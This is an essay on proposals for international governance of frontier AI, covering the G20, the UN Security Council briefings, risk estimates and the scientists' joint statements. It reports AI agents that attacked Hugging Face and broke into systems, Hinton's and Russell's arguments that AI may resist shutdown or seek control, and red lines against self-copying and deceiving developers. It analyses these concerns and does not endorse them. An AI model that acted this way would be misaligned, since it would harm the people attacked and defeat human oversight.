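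The G20 has the right members for this, since the United States, China, India, Japan and South Korea all belong to it, although only five of its 19 member countries signed the September call at the launch. G20 leaders normally act by consensus, so the Trump administration could insist on weakening any text before accepting it. The other members could go ahead without the United States, as they did in Johannesburg in 2025, when they adopted a declaration despite a US boycott of the summit, but they would then have the same problem as the September signatories.

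Informal standards agreed through the G20 have become law before. After the financial crisis, the G20 set up the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018 and whose name his "technology stability" board echoes. The FSB cannot compel countries to act, but its members agreed on how much loss the largest banks must be able to absorb, and national regulators turned much of this into binding rules. Those regulators already had power over banks and had just been through the crisis. Most governments have no comparable regulator for frontier developers, so Burnham would have to persuade them to create one and to agree on what it should enforce.

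China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang called for it at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, and his government suggested the city as its headquarters. Xi Jinping promoted the idea at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders that autumn. Chinese officials presented it largely as a way to share the benefits of AI and help developing countries build their own capacity, which is what most governments at the UN's Global Dialogue said they wanted.

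American allies might join a Chinese-led body if it offered them something. Britain joined China's Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in 2015 over American objections, and Germany, France and Italy soon followed. But a bank has money to lend, while an AI organisation would need chips, models or training to attract members, and China is short of the best chips itself. For frontier safety, even a body set up mainly for development would give other countries something they lack if its members could examine Chinese models. Without that access, it might help a ministry in Nairobi to adopt AI without giving it any information about the risks of the systems being built in Beijing.

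### Whether voluntary texts change anything

Critics of the Paris call object mainly to the lack of any way to enforce it. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the call lacked enforcement power. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had no objection to anything in the statement but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. He cited the February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI had banned the shooter's account months earlier without telling the police.

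AlgorithmWatch, a German civil rights group, objects to the whole approach. According to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, the group's director, Matthias Spielkamp, said of the September call that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. He argues that politicians have lost control of the companies, not of the technology. He says the European Union and the United States could deal with leading developers now by enforcing existing European law and laws against hacking, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions.

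This is the most practical of the criticisms, and it fits the Medicare case. It is less convincing about the United States, whose government could prosecute but has shown little interest in doing so. Europe can enforce its own rules for models sold there, which would be more useful than another declaration. But it could not send inspectors into a Chinese laboratory, so enforcement at home cannot replace an agreement.

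Defenders of voluntary texts reply that these texts build the coalition that binding rules need. The history of nuclear safety offers some support for this. In 1985 the International Atomic Energy Agency published voluntary guidelines on what a country should tell its neighbours about a release of radiation. The guidelines did not make the Soviet Union report the Chernobyl accident promptly the following year. But they gave governments a text to start from when they decided to write a binding convention, which they adopted five months after the accident. The Paris signatories' work could be similarly useful after a bad enough AI incident, but only if they write down which incidents count, how fast to report them and to whom, rather than making a general promise to improve early warning.

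A coalition can also make a treaty without the great powers. Canada and Norway helped lead the campaign for the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines, which more than 160 countries joined while the United States, Russia and China stayed out. Finland, Estonia and Latvia, all signatories of the September call, have recently left the landmine treaty because they fear Russia. The treaty is also a weaker precedent for AI than it seems, because the countries that joined had landmines to give up, while the September signatories have almost no frontier models. A treaty among them would have to work through what they buy, sell and host.

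Countries could also seek a narrower promise from more governments. Amodei told the Security Council in September that states should begin with targeted agreements that everyone could support, such as a ban on using AI to design biological weapons, ChannelNews reported. States have already banned the weapons themselves, so governments would give up little by agreeing. But the ban would not address most of the September signatories' concerns, and a government could accept it without letting anyone examine a model.

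The Paris signatories can keep some of their promises without waiting for the United States or China. Each government can protect whistleblowers and change its liability law through its own legislature. A Canadian hospital damaged by an American company's AI agent could then sue in a Canadian court, and the company would find the judgment hard to ignore if it had offices and customers in Canada.

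## What leading researchers ask governments to do

On 23 September 2026, four people briefed the UN Security Council on AI. Yoshua Bengio spoke as a scientist, and the other three were company heads: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. All four wanted better reporting of AI incidents. They disagreed about how far governments can rely on the companies, and about whether a few guarded models are safer than many open ones.

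The three executives had money at stake. OpenAI and Anthropic mainly sell access to models whose weights they keep secret, so a rule against publishing weights would cost them little and would hurt some of their competitors. Hugging Face is, as TIME notes, a for-profit platform for sharing open models, and the same rule could ruin it. Bengio has no comparable commercial interest, though the Canadian government funds his work on safer AI.

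### What Bengio asked for

Bengio named three global threats in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. He made three requests:

1. The science of AI risk should be independent of the companies, and countries should share a definition of an AI incident and a way to report one.
2. A real global dialogue should decide how the technology develops, instead of a small group in a few countries.
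3. Countries should work together on AI that is safe by design, and guarantee it through international agreements.

Bengio also wanted governments to license frontier AI, as they do medicines, aircraft and nuclear power. A developer would have to show independent experts that a system was safe to train, and then that it was safe to deploy. The licence to train matters because a system can do harm before it is deployed, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did while still in internal testing. But nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so a strict regulator might have to refuse every application until the science improves, and licensing could then work much like a pause.

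Bengio also wants governments to make developers buy liability insurance. If an insurer thought a company had a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, it would charge at least $100 million a year, and the company could save $50 million a year by halving the risk. This would reward safety without requiring a regulator to decide how companies should achieve it. It works badly for the largest disasters, because no insurer could pay for them. American law limits what the nuclear industry must pay after an accident to roughly $16 billion.

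The UN panel that Bengio co-chairs is not allowed to recommend policies, but he recommended several in his speech. A government that opposes licensing could cite the speech to question the panel's neutrality.

### What the executives proposed

Altman said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that people can align them, monitor them and keep them safe, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He wanted common standards for measuring abilities and risks, and a fast system for reporting and classifying incidents. He also proposed secure channels through which governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts could warn one another of new vulnerabilities.

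Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also asked for common tests for misuse and loss of control, and for a system to notify countries of incidents that matter to global security. His most demanding proposal was to enable states to assess frontier models and verify one another's commitments. Governments could use common tests to measure how dangerous a model is, but they would need verification to find out whether a rival is hiding a dangerous model.

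Amodei's position on domestic regulation is fairly close to Bengio's. In June he argued that third-party testing should be mandatory and that the government should be able to block models that pose unacceptable risks, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models*. But he was writing about permission to deploy a model, while Bengio would also require permission to train one.

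Delangue told the Council that the biggest risk was the "asymmetry of powerful AI", according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). He meant that attackers may have better AI than their victims, and that a handful of companies and countries are far ahead of the rest. He recommended open models to narrow these gaps. The Indian Express reported that his company relied on a Chinese model to defend itself during the July attack because comparable American tools had more restrictions.

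A model trained to refuse questions about hacking may refuse to help the victim of a break-in, because investigating the break-in involves asking about malicious code. A company can avoid this by running an open model on its own computers. But attackers can download the same model, and one successful defence doesn't show which side gains more. The alternative is a list of trusted defenders, as with Mythos 5, but a victim would have to be on the list before the attack.

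Delangue also suggested making companies share full agent traces, which are detailed records of what an agent did. Traces would make incident reports much harder to falsify, but someone could use the trace of a successful attack to repeat it.

### How likely loss of control is

At another UN meeting that month, Bengio said it was "almost certain" that some AIs would get through people's defences if capabilities kept growing and nobody solved alignment, according to *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026). He added that an AI might not need to defeat security software if it could persuade a person to help. The overall risk depends partly on whether researchers solve alignment in time, and he has said he doesn't know whether they will.

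In December 2024, Geoffrey Hinton put the chance that AI would contribute to human extinction within 30 years at 10 to 20 per cent, TMTPost reported. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). Hubinger's estimate is considerably more alarming because it covers a shorter period. If the risk were the same every year, Hinton's estimate would work out to about 0.35 to 0.75 per cent a year and Hubinger's to more than 1 per cent. Neither is based on a record of past cases, so they are better evidence of how worried two well-informed people are than of the true risk.

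In October, about 400 scientists signed a letter asking for an international body. Yann LeCun, who did not sign, argues that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, according to a Reuters report on the letter. The signatories partly agree. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* reports that the letter calls some of the incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". The letter's first remedy is also an engineering measure, under which developers would initially keep frontier models on computers with no connection to outside networks, with independent oversight.

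Someone who agrees with LeCun about the cause could therefore support much of the letter, including its demand that the proposed registry of incidents eventually become public. *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Nichols, 2026) treats public disclosure as the letter's main point. The remaining dispute is whether containment will be enough. Most customers want a model that can use the internet, so isolation can protect the public during testing but not after release. The European Union's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had said a few days earlier that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI.

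### Whether companies can slow down by themselves

Bengio told the Council that the race between companies "is not a law of nature" and is "the product of choices". He said the companies could slow down, but that nobody should count on it.

The executives agreed with the first half of this. Altman said that companies had slowed down unilaterally before and would do so again, according to Zee News. Amodei promised that Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary" to make sure each new release was safe, but said that managing the risks was too big a task for any one company. Those who briefed the Council disagreed over who should judge when slowing down is necessary, but none of them argued that it is impossible.

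A race can result from companies' own choices and still trap them, as in a prisoner's dilemma. A company six months ahead of its rivals can spend six extra months on safety without falling behind, but a company level with its rivals can't spend any. Voluntary restraint is therefore easiest for the leader and hardest in a close race. Bengio's licences would address this by slowing every company in a country at once. Slowing companies abroad would still require an agreement between states.

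Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook, has long argued that the potential value of AI is too great for developers to restrain themselves voluntarily. In July 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee, which also heard from Bengio and Amodei, that artificial general intelligence would be worth at least $14 quadrillion. He asked for a regulatory agency and binding rules for all developers, including a switch to shut down any system that broke into other computers or copied itself. The Hugging Face attack three years later would have triggered the shutdown rule.

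Russell also thinks developers are building AI in the wrong way. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he argues that a machine with a fixed goal has a reason to resist interference, and that making it unsure what people want would give it a reason to let them switch it off. This is one idea of what "safe by design" could mean, though nobody has built a frontier model this way. If it worked, governments could require a safe design instead of only testing for dangerous behaviour.

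### Why Hinton expects rivals to cooperate

Hinton made his case for cooperation in Shanghai in July 2025. He warned that AI agents would want to survive and gain more control to achieve the goals people gave them, as Yicai Global's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC* reported. He compared the situation to raising a tiger cub, according to Pandaily's *AI ‘Godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton Urges Global AI Cooperation at WAIC 2025* (2025). The owner has to get rid of the cub or make sure it never wants to kill anyone, and Hinton thinks AI is too useful for countries to get rid of.

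His argument for cooperation has four steps:

1. Governments will not cooperate on cyberattacks, autonomous weapons or faked videos, because they use these against one another.
2. No government wants AI to take power from people, so on this their interests coincide.
3. The methods that make AI benevolent may be largely separate from those that make it intelligent.
4. A country could therefore share the first kind with its rivals and keep its lead in the second.

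He proposed an international network of safety institutes to do this work. Zhang Xinyue (2025), reporting for TMTPost, calls it an international AI safety coalition.

The second step is very plausible, since a dictator has at least as much to lose from an AI takeover as an elected president. The third is doubtful. Researchers developed methods for training models on human ratings of their answers partly as safety research, and these methods then helped turn language models into products that hundreds of millions of people use. A method that makes AI obey reliably would also make it a better weapon. Some safety work is easier to separate, such as tests for deception or ways to shut a system down.

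The United States has set precedents both for sharing safety technology with rivals and for withholding it. In the early 1960s American officials deliberately let the Soviet government learn about the coded locks that prevented unauthorised use of American nuclear weapons, because a stolen Soviet bomb would have endangered Americans too. In the 1990s the United States declined to share the same technology with China.

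Transformer quotes Bengio making a similar argument from self-interest: "You want the other guy to follow some rules, and vice versa, right?" Agreeing on rules requires less goodwill than Hinton's proposal, because a government can want its rival to follow rules without wanting to teach it anything.

### Whether governments or companies are the greater danger

Bengio told Transformer that the public and the media pay too little attention to how AI could preserve monopolies or help politicians tighten their hold on power. The independent science he asks for would be a check on companies, but governments can obstruct it too. Until 11 October 2026, the Trump administration was stopping American developers from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to models for safety tests, according to Reuters.

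Altman told the Council that no person, company or country should be able to use the most powerful models to impose its worldview on everyone else. He also said "labs in San Francisco alone" cannot make the most important decisions. In New Delhi in February, he had proposed a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency and warned against centralising AI, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026).

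Altman made a more detailed proposal in the Financial Times on 1 July, calling for a US-led international forum that would set standards and provide impartial analysis, as SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reported. The forum would make AI technology available to countries and companies that took part and followed its rules. The US government had lifted its controls on Anthropic's models the day before, and a forum with published rules would at least be more predictable than such controls. But whoever writes the rules could still decide which countries are cut off, and China is unlikely to join on those terms.

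Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has made a similar shift. In early 2025 he described three global institutions: a research centre like CERN, an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and something like a UN to decide how people should use the technology. In July 2026 he proposed a standards body led by the United States. This would be easier to set up, since most frontier developers are American, but it could not reassure the United States' main rival as a shared inspectorate might. Google would also be one of the companies best placed to influence the standards.

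Like the speakers, the governments in the chamber disagreed. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that protecting the public could not be left to technology companies (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*, 2026). The American representative, Michael Kratsios, rejected a global regulator.

### Joint statements by Chinese and Western scientists

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together leading scientists from several countries to work on reducing AI risks. Bengio and Russell launched the series in 2023 with two Chinese colleagues, the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University. The fifth and latest meeting took place at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026, according to Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research.

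| Meeting | What the scientists asked for |
|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Registration of the most capable models; a third of AI research spending on safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines against AI that copies or improves itself without approval, seeks power or deceives its developers |
| Venice, September 2024 | An international coordinating body; proof to national authorities that a system will not cross the red lines |
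| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safety tests before release, including tests by third parties; red lines; research on safe design |
| London, April 2026 | Joint prevention of AI cyberattacks and biological misuse |

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), known as the Venice statement, has the most developed plan. It would require developers to prove that their systems are safe to authorities in their own countries, where inspectors have legal powers, and suggests making market access depend on compliance with global standards, as Gardels reports. It also asks states to prepare for emergencies and support research on independent verification.

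In London the scientists warned that, on current trends, non-state actors with limited technical ability could have some of a state's cyberattack capabilities within a year. Earlier statements focused more on AI that escapes control. The change may reflect the arrival of models that are very good at hacking. It also makes the request easier for Washington and Beijing to accept, because helping to stop criminals would not require either to restrain its own developers.

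Some of these scientists have access to their governments, though they do not speak for them. Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Chinese Communist Party's Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned that summer that self-improving AI could escape control, according to the *Special Edition* of the newsletter AI Safety in China. A year later Xi Jinping called for constant work on measures to "forestall loss of control", in a speech quoted in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute wants a treaty and chose quotations that suggest one is possible, but Chinese leaders do now use the scientists' vocabulary in public.

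### Researchers who think the agenda is misdirected

Some researchers think talk of losing control of AI distracts governments from harms that are already happening. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors made this case in 2023 in reply to the open letter asking for a six-month pause. They wanted regulators to address the exploitation of workers, the use of people's data without permission, synthetic media and the power of a few companies. Companies cause these harms through ordinary decisions, so governments can address the harms now without making predictions about superintelligence.

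The criticism is strong where the two agendas compete for the same officials and summit time, but people can be concerned about both kinds of harm. Maria Ressa, Bengio's co-chair on the UN panel, has spent years fighting online disinformation and also supports the panel's work on the dangers of advanced systems. She told an interviewer that people who cannot tell fact from fiction cannot have a democracy, allAfrica reported. Shared incident reports could serve both causes if incidents were defined to include harm to workers and voters as well as break-ins.

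A second complaint is that safety rules protect the companies that ask for them. In 2023 LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying for rules that would let a few companies control AI. If compulsory testing cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.1 per cent of the revenue of a company with $20 billion in sales, but all the revenue of a start-up with $20 million in sales. A government can exempt small developers, but it then has to decide what to do about one with a dangerous model.

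The companies' interests do not explain the whole agenda. Many of the scientists who signed the October letter have no frontier product to protect, and they asked for stricter measures than the executives did. Company proposals still deserve a close reading, since The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* argues that principles Altman published also serve to justify OpenAI's business decisions.

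Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University oppose keeping powerful AI in a few hands. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that this strategy concentrates power and leaves society relying on a barrier that will eventually fail. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, which leaves time to adapt. They prefer to build resilience through measures such as stronger cybersecurity and better defences against disease. Their forecast looks weaker after a year in which AI agents broke into a company and a government website, though the attacks also illustrate why they recommend stronger defences. They too favour incident reporting, which has wider support than any other proposal in this section.

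### Who should receive the gains

Altman and Amodei both propose sharing the benefits of AI, but not control over it, with those who meet certain conditions. Altman's forum would offer the technology to those who follow its rules. In a 2024 essay, Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies first secure a lead in AI, then share the benefits with a growing number of countries in exchange for their support.

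LeCun wants countries to own their AI, and he argued for open-source AI at the UN Security Council in December 2024. Belshaw's *On the importance of Open Source AI* describes LeCun's project Tapestry, in which a global consortium would train a shared frontier model and each partner would build its own version to suit its culture and industries. Tapestry would share power, because nobody could switch off a partner's copy. It would also make most of the limits Bengio wants much harder to enforce.

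In *A Call for Expanding the AI Frontier for All* (2025), Yejin Choi of Stanford University asked the Council to support AI that is accessible as well as powerful. If small models could do what now takes a large data centre, poorer countries would depend less on American companies. The same progress would undermine agreements that rely on counting chips.

The scientists most worried about losing control of AI say less about sharing its benefits. Bengio wants everyone to take part in decisions that affect everyone, which concerns control more than money. Hinton has recommended a universal basic income to the British government, but that would redistribute wealth within one country. Russell estimates that raising everyone on Earth to a comfortable Western standard of living would multiply world output about tenfold, but he doesn't propose how countries should divide it. Hassabis says that society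 must distribute the gains fairly, and he considers how to do so a political question. Zhang reported that Yao has warned of a growing digital divide. Yao also expects people worldwide to live better if countries govern AI safety well, according to Yicai Global's *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*.

| Person or group | Instrument favoured | Main reason | View on global distribution |
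|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio | Licences, liability insurance and international agreements | Companies will not reliably restrain themselves | Everyone should share in the decisions |
| Altman | US-led forum, common standards and incident reports | AI could outpace institutions | Access for those who follow the rules |
| Amodei | Narrow agreements, common tests and verification | Misuse and loss of control are too big for one company | Democracies share benefits in return for support |
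| Delangue | Open models and compulsory disclosure of agent traces | Unequal access leaves defenders exposed | Spread capabilities and control widely |
| Hinton | International network of safety institutes | No government wants an AI takeover | Basic income at home; no global scheme found |
| Russell | Regulator, shutdown rules and safe design | The prize is too large for voluntary restraint | Everyone could be far richer; no scheme found |
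| Hassabis | US-led standards body | Frontier AI needs common standards | Fair distribution, left to politics |
| Scientists in the International Dialogues | Red lines, safety tests and joint prevention | The dangers cross borders | No joint scheme found; Yao fears a digital divide |
| LeCun | Open-source models trained by a consortium | Closed models give a few companies control | Every country should own its AI |
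| Choi | Research on accessible AI | Too few people can use or shape AI | Widen access for all |
| Gebru, Bender and co-authors | Transparency and accountability rules | Companies already cause harm | Oppose profits for a few; no global scheme found |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Resilience | Restricting AI concentrates power | Wide use of AI; no transfer scheme found |
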